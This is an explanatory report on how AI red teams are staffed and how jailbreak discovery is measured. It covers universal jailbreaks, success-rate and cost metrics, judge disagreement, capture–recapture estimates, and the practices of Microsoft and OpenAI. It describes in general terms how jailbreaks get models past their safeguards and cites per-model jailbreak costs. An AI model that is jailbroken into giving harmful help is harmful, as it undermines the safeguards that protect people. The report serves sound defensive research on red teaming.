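# How AI red teams are organised, and how their composition affects the discovery of jailbreaks

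## What an AI red team is and how its members differ

An AI red team attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, so that they can be repaired before others exploit them. The team may consist of people, computer programs or both, and it works on behalf of an organisation with a stake in the system's safety. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the programs that generate replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Model developers, government institutes and outside contractors all run red teams. A red team's findings go to the defenders, the staff who build and repair the model's protections.

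Red teams vary widely in their membership. One may consist of a few salaried experts, another of several hundred strangers competing for a prize, and another mostly of software. Anyone paying for a red team will want to know whether a different team, given the same money and hours, would find more ways past a model's protections, or different ones.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A model's safeguards are the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, and they add other safeguards around it. Separate programs called classifiers scan the model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks harmful, while staff or software monitor accounts and can close those that misuse the service. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish these two levels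 because a tester working with an early version of a model may encounter its refusals but not the outer layers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, liken the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with its own holes. No single layer has to be perfect, because another may block what it misses.

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A single success, such as getting a chatbot to write one insulting sentence, can embarrass the developer without giving anyone much help in doing harm. Defenders worry far more about a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons.

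Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, explain the worry about universal jailbreaks by considering what a novice would need to carry out a long technical process. Because the process has many steps, a jailbreak that unlocks one question in ten would leave most of the work undone. The answers also have to be specific enough to follow and reliably accurate, because the novice lacks the training to check them. A universal jailbreak meets all of these conditions, in effect turning the model into a version of itself without safeguards.

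Narrower jailbreaks can still have large consequences. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that researchers have found universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also report that an alleged narrow jailbreak, useful only for cyberattacks, led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. A red team that reported only universal jailbreaks would omit some of what defenders need to know.

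Ten rewordings of one trick exploit the same weakness, so they form a single jailbreak family and count as one discovery. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, does not measure discovery, because an attacker who repeats one dependable trick a thousand times will score close to 100 per cent but will have found only one family. The discovery rate, the number of new jailbreak families found per unit of effort, such as an hour of an attacker's time, is more useful for comparing teams.

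### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s, when it set up teams to attack classified systems and report what they found. In the 1990s, other organisations hired groups of experts, then known as tiger teams, for much the same purpose.

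Military planners had already faced the question of whom to put on a red team. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board advised the US Department of Defense that members could be chosen for subject expertise, an unusual professional or cultural perspective, or imagination, and could come from inside or outside the organisation. It warned that a team could be "captured" by the bureaucracy whose plans it was supposed to challenge.

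One of the Board's cases is an early experiment in working without specialists. Advisers to the US missile defence programme feared that it was overlooking crude, cheap countermeasures. The programme gathered about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, gave them no classified information, and asked them to design and often build ways of defeating the defence system with commercial parts. Each mission had new participants. After more than a dozen missions, several of the participants' devices had worked in real flight tests, but the Board could not tell whether the work had much influence on the missile defence programme.

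Language models changed red teaming. Someone who attacks a computer network usually looks for a specific mistake, such as a misconfigured access control, which engineers can often fix with a small change to the code. A language model accepts any text, and nobody can list every sentence a user might write. In *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, a position paper by a literary scholar, Shoemaker (2025) observes that technical papers keep describing language as the most extensive attack surface (everything an attacker can try to exploit) these systems have. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, add that models fail unpredictably, that the reason for a failure often remains unclear afterwards, and that many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix.

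The failures are also harder to recognise. Anyone can tell that something went wrong when an intruder copies a customer database, but judging a model's answer about a dangerous pathogen can take a specialist, because the danger depends on whether the answer is correct, whether it is detailed enough to use and whether any library would supply the same information. Sinha and colleagues therefore advise computer-security teams to bring in chemists or virologists when the concern is weapons, and psychologists or sociologists when it is harm to users' mental health. Ahmad and colleagues expect this need to grow, because as models reason better in advanced fields, people will have to know more to judge how risky an answer is.

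Researchers disagree about whether AI red teaming should remain a branch of computer security. Sinha and colleagues think it should, because real attackers target a system's weakest point, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Their opponents think AI is different enough that computer security would impose the wrong structure on it. For now the two communities barely overlap. In a review cited by Sinha and colleagues, none of the 69 papers on computer-security red teams recorded an attack on an AI component. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) reports a related complaint, that the red teaming of generative AI is fragmented and lacks standard methods.

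### How teams differ

For this report, the most important difference between red team members is skill. An attack specialist is skilled at getting past safeguards. A subject specialist knows a field that can be misused to cause harm, such as biology, and can judge whether an answer is dangerous. A generalist tests for many kinds of harm without deep expertise in any one attack method or subject.

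A harmless example shows how the two specialists' jobs differ. Suppose a bakery chain instructs the chatbot on its website never to reveal the recipe for its best-selling cake. An attack specialist spends an afternoon on an adaptive attack, meaning that she revises each attempt based on the chatbot's earlier responses. She gets a full page of quantities, oven temperatures and timings. A pastry chef reads the page and sees ten times too much baking soda, which would make the cake inedible, so the model has evidently made the recipe up. The chef then reads the transcripts that the attack specialist discarded and finds a remark about resting the batter overnight, which no published recipe mentions and which would explain the cake's texture. Working alone, the chef would have given up after a polite refusal, while the attack specialist would have reported the invented recipe as a leak and missed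 the real leak in the remark about the batter.

Defenders can sometimes put a subject expert's knowledge in writing. Sharma and colleagues had a program grade each answer against a model-written list of points that a correct answer should contain. If the list is right, a team of attack specialists can then work without a chemist.

Two interview studies suggest that subject specialists are scarce in red teaming, at least among the people researchers manage to reach. All 22 practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had a background in computer science. *Organization Matters* (2025) covers 17 people in or close to red teaming in China, including company employees, outsourced testers, engineers and product managers. Only one was a domain expert, in risk and crisis management. Neither sample is necessarily representative. In the first study, 15 of the 22 participants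 were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people its researchers approached in industry agreed to talk.

Teams also differ in how long people stay. A fixed team keeps the same members and the same target. A rotating team deliberately replaces its members or moves them between targets, as the missile defence programme did with its young engineers.

Red teams also differ in their relation to the developer. Internal red teamers are employees, while external ones may be individual experts, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming as a service. Ahmad and colleagues see internal teams as useful for early guidance and for work that must stay in-house because of legal or intellectual-property concerns. They value external teams for their independence and for knowledge the company lacks. An open crowd is a looser kind of external team whose members join through a public competition,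 a live event or a bounty programme, in which the developer pays for each finding that meets its conditions.

Finally, the attacker may be a person, a program or a combination. In manual red teaming, people write the inputs and read the replies. In automated red teaming, a program generates the inputs, often with a language model, and sometimes also grades the replies. In a mixed team, people might write the first attacks and a program might produce many variants of them. Teams can combine these characteristics in different ways, so an internal team can be rotating and mixed, and an open crowd can include both attack specialists and people who have never attempted a jailbreak.

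### Why a simple comparison misleads

A developer that switches its red team from its own specialists to an open crowd almost certainly changes several other things at the same time. If the specialists report twelve new jailbreak families in three months and the crowd then reports thirty, those other changes may explain some of the difference.

Red teams differ most obviously in their time and access. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises from public accounts and found that resources varied with the type of team. Crowds worked under time limits and reached the model only through a programming interface. Subject experts had looser limits on time and computing power, and sometimes a version of the model without its safeguards. Where language models did the attacking, the organisers usually needed full access to the target's internal parameters.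 The crowds tended to attack where success came easily, and may have left harder areas untouched. Because the crowds were also short of time, these six cases cannot show whether that pattern is specific to crowds or would appear in any team with so little time.

The target matters at least as much. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his red team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies gave rough figures for how long the team needs to find a universal jailbreak. On the same model, it took around five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and around ten minutes for other harmful categories. The latest models from different companies took between thirty minutes and five hours. Two equally skilled groups could therefore differ thirtyfold in speed because only one was assigned the biological requests. Release date also matters. The team broke one model in ten minutes with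 an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours for another released six months later. If defenders fix what one team finds before a second team begins, the second team faces a harder target and will look worse.

Instructions also influence what testers try. Ahmad and colleagues describe some briefs that let testers explore freely and others that specify the domain, the imagined attacker and the report format. They note that a chat window encourages open exploration, while a data-labelling tool directs testers to set tasks. Pay may also have an effect, though it is hard to guess how. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000, with the amount depending on success. Such a prize could attract better attackers, or it could lead them to refine one promising method when an hourly wage would have let them try several unusual ones.

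Studies also define success differently, so a method that works on three-quarters of the test questions can pass in one study and fail in another. In Sharma and colleagues' exercise, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all ten test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later study of the same kind of defence, requires success on more than five of eight questions for a "high-risk vulnerability", again at half the unprotected model's score.

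The terms of entry affect who joins a red team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that strict confidentiality agreements may already be keeping some capable jailbreakers out of bounty programmes. If they are right, the results of an open programme show only what people willing to sign such agreements found.

A fair comparison would give both teams the same fixed version of a model, the same access, brief and terms, and the same judges, who would not know which team wrote what. Teams with equal budgets would still seldom have equal time, because a virologist's hour costs more than a crowdworker's. Whoever designs the comparison therefore has to decide whether to equalise budgets or hours.

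## How the rate of jailbreak discovery is measured

Suppose a red team spends 40 hours and $8,000 testing one chatbot. Its first success comes after three hours, and 300 of its 500 attempts succeed in total. The defenders sort these 300 jailbreaks by the weakness each one exploits and find four families. A report on this exercise could give an attack success rate of 60 per cent, a time to the first jailbreak of three hours, a total of four families, and a cost of $27 per jailbreak or $2,000 per family. Another team might do better on some of these measures and worse on others, so a claim that it "finds more" means little without a stated measure.

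### Four measures

Researchers report the attack success rate far more often than any other measure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Sixty-six gave an attack success rate, and only 11 measured how varied the attacks were.

Success rates can measure different things. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), they usually give the share of harmful requests that the attacker got answered, rather than the share of attempts that worked. The result then depends heavily on how many tries each request gets, so a red team that sends more attempts can outscore an equally skilled one. One published comparison credited a new method with 89 per cent against 31 per cent for an older one, but the new method had 392 answers per request to choose from and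 the older method had one. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 tries give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, unaltered, to an older Llama 2 model fifty times each, and 83 per cent of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreak methods had scored 88 per cent in an earlier study, though with a different judge.

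Measuring the time to the first jailbreak takes effort into account. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) does this with survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. An automated attacker tries up to ten plans for each harmful task against an AI agent (a model that can operate software tools) and stops at the first plan that works. A discovery curve then shows the share of tasks the attacker has broken after one plan, two plans and so on. Adding up the heights of the curve gives a single score, called the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. The score is 10 if the first plan always works and 1 if only the tenth ever does, although the final success rate is 100 per cent in both cases.

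Talokar and colleagues also estimate the hazard, which is the chance that the next plan succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. They compare hazards within each task so that a few very hard tasks cannot distort the result. They used the method to compare attacks in different languages, but it would work equally well for kinds of attacker. The method ignores everything after the first success, so a team that takes five hours to find its first jailbreak and then finds four unrelated weaknesses in the sixth looks worse than a team that succeeds after ten minutes and never finds anything else.

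The number of distinct jailbreak families a red team finds is the closest measure of how well it serves its purpose. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts only validated vulnerabilities towards its discovery rate. It also checks whether each vulnerability reappears in independent trials and how much it differs from public attacks, since a team can quickly fill a list by copying from forums.

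Cost per jailbreak allows comparisons between people and programs, even though an hour of a person's work is hard to equate with an hour of a program's. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques against leading models. The report estimates that finding one universal jailbreak costs an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they exclude the wages of the people who built them.

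The cost of finding a jailbreak also depends on the attacker's procedure. For chemical requests to Grok 4.5, Timm and colleagues estimate $102 for an attacker who tries each candidate jailbreak on eight requests before paying for a full test, and $719 for one who fully tests every candidate. Both estimates use the same model and candidates.

### How judges decide that an attack succeeded

All four measures need a judge, a person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Most papers take the definition of harm used for that decision from another source. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none.

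To see how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same 2,080 answers, which two older Llama models had given under two kinds of attack. For one of the attacks, the lead author also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successes. That attack's measured success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges classified 918 of the answers as failures and 10 as successes. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 hand-labelled successes.

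Some of the disagreement came from error, such as one judge flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. Much of it came from defining success in two ways, as the model doing what the request asked or as its answer being able to cause harm. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an obvious joke about a car that runs on pizza. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts the joke as a successful attack, while a person may decide that it could not fool anybody. Another model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce, which was a failure according to the human label.

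The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent if only the top score did. Two judges differed on which Llama model was easier to break, although the human labels showed little difference between the models. Those labels come from one person and cover two old models, so Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

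In a stricter test at FAR.AI, Timm and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the attacker's original goal and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. When they compared the automated grader's verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, they found that it had wrongly accepted 2.3 per cent of the failures and missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. It missed 33 per cent in biology and 11 per cent in cybersecurity, so a biology team would lose credit for about three times as large a share of its successes as a cybersecurity team. The human labellers were experienced red teamers without expertise in the subjects, and nobody checked whether the answers were scientifically correct, so an invented answer like the cake recipe in the bakery example might have passed.

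A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two models and still bias a comparison between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of all attacks succeed against each model and the judge classifies 80 per cent of the results correctly on each. The measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent, because the judge counts more failed attacks as successes on the first model and misses more successful attacks on the second. The same could happen in a comparison of two red teams if one favours a style of attack that produces rambling answers, which some judges misclassify as compliance.

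Human checks on a sample of each team's results would reveal such a bias and allow a correction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) multiplies the judge's rates by about 58 to 60 per cent, because human annotators in its first audit agreed with the judge on only that proportion of the answers it had labelled jailbroken.

### Removing duplicates

After the judge has decides which jailbreaks succeeded, someone has to decide which successes count as the same discovery. Timm and colleagues do this by comparing the techniques that each jailbreak combines, drawn from a list of 67. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques across the two, leaving out any technique that every candidate contains. For example, two jailbreaks that each use four techniques and share three have five different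 techniques between them, so their overlap is 0.6. If both jailbreaks in a pair are equally reliable, FAR.AI's formula counts this pair as 1.25 jailbreaks, an identical pair as one, and a pair with no techniques in common as two.

Comparing jailbreaks by how attackers built them is quick and repeatable, but it is only an indirect measure of the underlying weakness. Two inputs that look nothing alike may rely on the same gap in a filter. A more direct test would be to fix the weakness behind one jailbreak and see whether the other still works, though only the defenders can do that.

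Without such a correction, a large count can mislead. When an experienced red teamer chose 500 combinations by hand, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones (6.3%). However, across subjects and across the two models that were jailbroken, the hand-picked attacks succeeded most where the random ones did. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made attacks on the same weak points more reliable but did not find different kinds of weakness. The expert may therefore have added few new families of jailbreak, despite the much higher success rate.

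### A simple model of a team

A small model shows how skill and overlap combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose attacker $i$ finds family $j$ at a constant rate of $r_{ij}$ per hour and works for $t_i$ hours. The chance that the whole team misses family $j$ is $e^{-\sum_i r_{ij}t_i}$, so the expected number of families it finds is

$$\sum_j \left(1 - e^{-\sum_i r_{ij}t_i}\right).$$

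Suppose there are three families of jailbreaks and the team has 20 hours in total, divided equally among its members. An attack specialist finds the family they know best at a rate of 0.20 per hour and each of the other two at 0.01 per hour. A generalist finds each family at 0.05 per hour.

Two specialists in the same family have a 98 per cent chance of finding it, because 0.20 times 20 is 4 and $1 - e^{-4}$ is 0.98. They have an 18 per cent chance of finding each of the other two families. Adding the three chances shows that they find 1.34 families on average.

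| Team (20 hours in total) | Expected families found |
|---|---|
| Two specialists in the same family | 1.34 |
| Two generalists | 1.90 |
| Three specialists with specialities drawn at random | 1.92 |
| Three specialists in different families | 2.31 |

Counting repeats, a specialist makes 0.22 finds an hour and a generalist makes 0.15. The two matching specialists are ahead for about the first seven hours, but after that they mostly rediscover jailbreaks they have already found, and the generalists overtake them. Choosing candidates by their individual scores would therefore select the two matching specialists, who are the worst team in the table.

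The best team has one specialist for each family, but defenders can only assemble it if they know the families beforehand. They often know some from earlier exercises or published attacks and can hire accordingly, but they can't do this for a weakness that nobody has found yet. If each of the three specialists is strong in a family chosen at random, so that two or all three may share one, the expected number found drops to 1.92, barely more than the generalists find.

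The model simplifies by assuming that attackers never share ideas and that their discovery rates stay constant, although real productivity changes as people spend longer on a target.

### What finding nothing shows

The same arithmetic helps to interpret an exercise in which a team finds no jailbreaks. If the team finds jailbreaks at a rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of finding none in $T$ hours is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $rT$ is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about $3/T$. After 300 hours without a jailbreak, the bound is 0.01 per hour, so the same team might still need only another 100 hours, on average, to break the model.

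Timm and colleagues use this rule for models that none of their candidates broke, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives a lower limit of about $14,200 on the average cost of a universal jailbreak in each subject they tested, though a lucky attacker could pay less.

The bound assumes one constant rate, and real exercises often violate that assumption. Attackers differ in ability, for a start. If beginners with almost no chance of success worked 270 of the 300 hours, the skilled attackers worked only 30, and the bound on their rate is 0.1 per hour, ten times higher. The number of hours may itself be a guess. To measure effort in Anthropic's bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues inferred working time from usage logs, calibrated against a survey in which participants may have overstated their hours. An inflated $T$ makes the bound look tighter than it is. (A later section applies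 the bound to real programmes.)

Developers also retrain the models being tested, so hours spent on last month's version provide little evidence about the current one. Even repeating the same training can produce a model with different weak points, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* indicates.

The bound also covers only the kinds of attack that the team tried. FAR.AI's toolkit contains no adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues put off because of their expense. Its 1,500 candidates produced no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but researchers have found universal jailbreaks for that model, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported.

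### Estimating what remains unfound

A team that has found some families will want to know how many are left. The natural first step is to plot the number of families found against hours worked and see whether the curve is levelling off. Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program to make it fail. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) noted that ecologists had worked on this problem for decades, because they have to estimate how many species a forest contains from a limited sample. He treats each distinct behaviour of the tested program as a species.

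One of his examples shows why a glance at the curve can mislead. Between hours 12 and 24 of a fuzzer's run on an image-reading library, the expected wait for a new path through the code rose from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. Yet discovery seemed to have sped up, because the latest new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours and only 31 seconds old at 24 hours.

The Good–Turing estimate is steadier. It divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of observations to estimate the chance that the next observation will be a new species. In Böhme's run, that chance fell from about seven in a million at 12 hours to less than one in a million at 24. Suppose a red team finds 40 working jailbreaks that fall into 12 families, six of which turned up only once. The chance that the next working jailbreak belongs to a new family is then about 6 in 40, or 15 per cent. *Assurances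 in Software Testing* (2018) extends the idea to runs with no failures, using the chance of seeing any new behaviour as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates the total number of species. It squares the number seen once, divides by twice the number seen twice, and adds the result to the number already found. For the red team, that gives 12 + 36/6, or about 18 families, six of them not yet found. These estimates can be unstable. The formula gives about 6,370 paths from Böhme's figures at 12 hours but about 5,200 at 24 hours, which is fewer than the 5,392 the fuzzer had found by the end of the week. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes to test how far fuzzing teams can trust such estimates.

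Capture–recapture estimates how many jailbreak families exist from the overlap between two red teams' findings. Ecologists use the method to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one red team finds 12 families, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four remain undiscovered.

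That calculation assumes the teams search independently and every family is equally easy to find. If both teams learned their methods from the same forum, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Hiring people with complementary skills can help the teams find more jailbreaks, but their lists will then hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

Good–Turing and Chao1 depend on knowing how often each family turned up, so red teams make these estimates harder when they discard duplicates. A bounty that pays only the first person to report a weakness gives others little reason to report it again. The estimates also depend on how defenders define a family. If they split one broad family into six narrow ones, the number of families seen only once may rise sharply, which would raise the estimate of what remains undiscovered.

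Attackers also change their methods as they learn. Böhme's fuzzer did so by building on inputs that had worked. Ten minutes into the run, it had reached 70.5 per cent of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7 per cent five minutes later, but it reached 83.3 per cent. A red teamer's new idea could upset a forecast in the same way, with far fewer observations to smooth out the error. Over longer runs on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates became more accurate despite this bias. However, even a perfect estimate would cover only what the same fuzzer could reach with unlimited time. For a red team, that means the families its current members would eventually find by working as they do now, which may be far fewer than a different team could find.

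### The Hong–Page theorem and its critics

In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem that seems to favour mixed teams, which they summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, people search for the best solution to a problem. Each person improves on a starting point until they get stuck, and then a colleague who sees a further step takes over. Hong and Page assume that nobody can reach the best solution from every starting point, that wherever one person gets stuck someone else in the population can make progress, and that one type of problem solver is the best on average.

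They then draw a very large pool of people from this population. The pool contains many copies of each type, so a group of its most able members consists entirely of copies of the single best type, who all get stuck in the same places before reaching the best solution. A large enough random group contains every type, so somebody can always take the next step until the group reaches the best solution.

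The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, calls these arguments "fundamentally flawed". She found an error in the theorem as stated, and objects that the repaired version does little more than restate its assumptions, since a group with someone who can get past each obstacle will beat copies of one person who gets stuck. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the copies and the random selection have nothing to do with diversity or ability as such. It also gives counterexamples for when certain assumptions are dropped, and derives a theorem that ability trumps diversity from revised assumptions.

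The criticism is persuasive about staffing. To apply the theorem, a defender would have to know that at least one available attacker could find each weakness in the model, and nobody knows this about undiscovered weaknesses. The theorem also relies on people sharing their partial progress, which competitors for a prize have good reason not to do.

Overlap between attackers is still a concern, because those who top the same leaderboard may have got there with the same tricks, like the two matching specialists in the model above. A defender can check for this by comparing which families each attacker has found before. But skilled enough attackers can make up for overlap. If the two matching specialists found the other families at 0.06 an hour instead of 0.01, they would find 2.38 families in 20 hours, slightly more than the three complementary specialists.

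## How developers, governments and contractors staff their red teams

Microsoft keeps a permanent red team of employees and calls in subject specialists when it needs them. OpenAI assembles a different group of outsiders for each campaign, and in 2023 it invited experts to join a pool it could draw from. Anthropic has at various times used crowdworkers, subject experts and bounty hunters. In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let staff from outside evaluation organisations work inside their offices. Public information about these arrangements comes mainly from the organisations themselves and from journalists. These accounts describe the arrangements but don't show whether they work, because no account compares two ways of staffing a team on the same model.

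### The first red teamers

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, formal red teams for language models barely existed. Most jailbreaks came from people who posted screenshots on Twitter and Reddit, and even the developers relied on collections kept by a few prolific posters. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people from this scene in December 2022 and January 2023. They first approached the most active participants in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others.

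The 28 interviewees included research scientists, a penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission), an artist, a game designer and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some had doctorates and others had only finished high school. Four called what they did "red teaming", and six called it "prompt engineering".

Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build a theory from interviews instead of testing an existing one. They attached 265 different tags to more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts, then grouped the tags. In the resulting theory, red teamers look for a model's limits, mean no harm, write their inputs by hand, build on one another's work and have an "alchemist mindset". An alchemist mindset means mixing things together to see what happens, without much idea why it works. One interviewee compared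 it to hacking at something with a machete.

Few of these people belonged to a formal team, but they borrowed and adapted each other's jailbreaks and were careful to give credit. One insisted that most of the examples in his post came from other people. This sharing helps newcomers learn quickly. It probably also leads many people to the same jailbreak families, a drawback for a defender who wants to find new ones.

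Parts of the theory reflect the choice of participants. Inie and colleagues set out to study people who write attacks by hand, so they unsurprisingly found a manual activity. They also recruited people who published their jailbreaks openly, who are unlikely to admit to malice in an interview. The study covers the field's first months, before companies had hired many red teamers.

### Microsoft's core team and its subject experts

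Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018. At first, the team mainly tested for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older machine-learning systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes its more recent work, which by October 2024 came to more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

Microsoft's red team finds problems, and the staff responsible for each product fix them. The company's Office of Responsible AI works with the red team to define which content counts as harmful, and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks. This leaves the red team free to design tests for a particular product, but its members have to test for many kinds of problem. In one operation they found a well-known kind of security flaw, unrelated to language models, in an outdated video component. In others they tested how chatbots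 respond to a user who has lost a loved one or who talks about self-harm. They play both deliberate attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that this breadth helps because the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses in a product. A tester who looks only at the model, or only at the surrounding software, will miss some of those weaknesses. Simple methods also often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Both points favour a core team of generalists, at least for finding the weaknesses that real attackers are likely to use.

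Red teams bring in subject specialists when nobody on the core team can judge an answer. A language model can grade simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They consulted outside experts in "multiple operations", but don't say how many. The experts assessed the answers the core team had extracted, as the pastry chef did in the bakery example.

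The team also tries to write down what experts know. When the paper came out, the team was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for conversations with distressed users. The guidelines describe relevant scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity. A red teamer without clinical training could then run the tests alone, but would still need someone with that training to notice what the guidelines miss.

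Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one family of Microsoft models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and found that safety training in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. They leave open how well this holds for languages with less training data. They also say that translating a test is not enough where people disagree about what is harmful, and recommend that people from different cultures design the tests together.

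As Microsoft released more AI products, testing each one entirely by hand became impractical. Its red team built PyRIT, a free software toolkit that generates variations on an attack and scores the replies, and now uses it heavily. People still decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole products and define new kinds of harm. They also read a lot of disturbing material, so Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to let members step away when needed and to support their mental health.

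This division of labour is clear and fits how scarce subject specialists seem to be. However, Microsoft chose the paper's five case studies as illustrations, and they cannot show how many dangerous answers the core team failed to recognise and so never sent to an expert.

### How OpenAI chooses an external team

OpenAI gives outside experts a larger role. They write attacks as well as judge answers, and the company chooses them separately for each campaign, its term for a round of testing on a particular model or issue. Ahmad and colleagues describe the procedure, and OpenAI's shorter *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) adds a later example.

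OpenAI's procedure begins with a threat model, a structured analysis of what could go wrong and who might cause it. Staff consider where early tests suggest the model has become more capable, which content rules earlier models broke, and how people are likely to use the new model.

The staff then choose priority domains, such as cybersecurity, law or election interference. They make this first choice themselves because they have seen test results that outsiders have not. Ideally, each domain comes with a question or hypothesis that specifies the risk, its possible victims and its source. For cybersecurity, the staff might ask whether the model would make an attack meaningfully faster, cheaper or less dependent on expertise. They also consider whether a domain needs human testers, since a trustworthy benchmark may already cover it.

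Developers then match red teamers' expertise to the domains being tested. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act autonomously and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and with bias in pictures was more relevant. The campaign for the o1 models covered natural science, requests for help in planning real-world attacks, AI research and resistance to jailbreaks. Besides profession, Ahmad and colleagues mention education, age, gender, location and languages as considerations.

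Finally, the outsiders can change the testing plan. Suppose early tests show that a new voice model imitates regional accents well. The staff worry about telephone fraud, so they recruit a bank's fraud investigator and native speakers of several dialects. On the first day, the investigator explains that some fraudsters pose as a victim's grandchild. The staff had not considered this kind of fraud, so the team adds young voices to its tests.

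That last step can only partly correct the staff's first guesses, because those guesses determined who took part. If nobody at OpenAI had thought of fraud, there would have been no investigator to suggest a better test.

The procedure also sorts people by the kind of harm they know about, whereas a jailbreak family is a weakness in the safeguards. A chemist and a lawyer could get past a model's refusals with the same trick, so a team that covers ten domains might still find only one or two families. OpenAI made resistance to jailbreaks a separate area in the o1 campaign, so it evidently did not expect subject experts alone to cover attack methods. Neither account describes a way to check whether two attack specialists know the same tricks.

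### The OpenAI Red Teaming Network

Before 2023, OpenAI recruited outside experts for individual projects, usually ahead of a major launch. It then set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it could call on at any stage of a product's development. In its public invitation, OpenAI said it would choose members for each project by expertise, so members should not expect to test every model. A member might contribute as little as five hours a year.

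Judging by its recruitment, OpenAI's Red Teaming Network is a pool of subject specialists. The invitation to join listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, anthropology, finance and cybersecurity, but not jailbreaking. Applicants needed experience in a relevant field, but not technical skill or experience with AI. They could not have conflicts of interest, and OpenAI favoured multilingual people from varied backgrounds and places.

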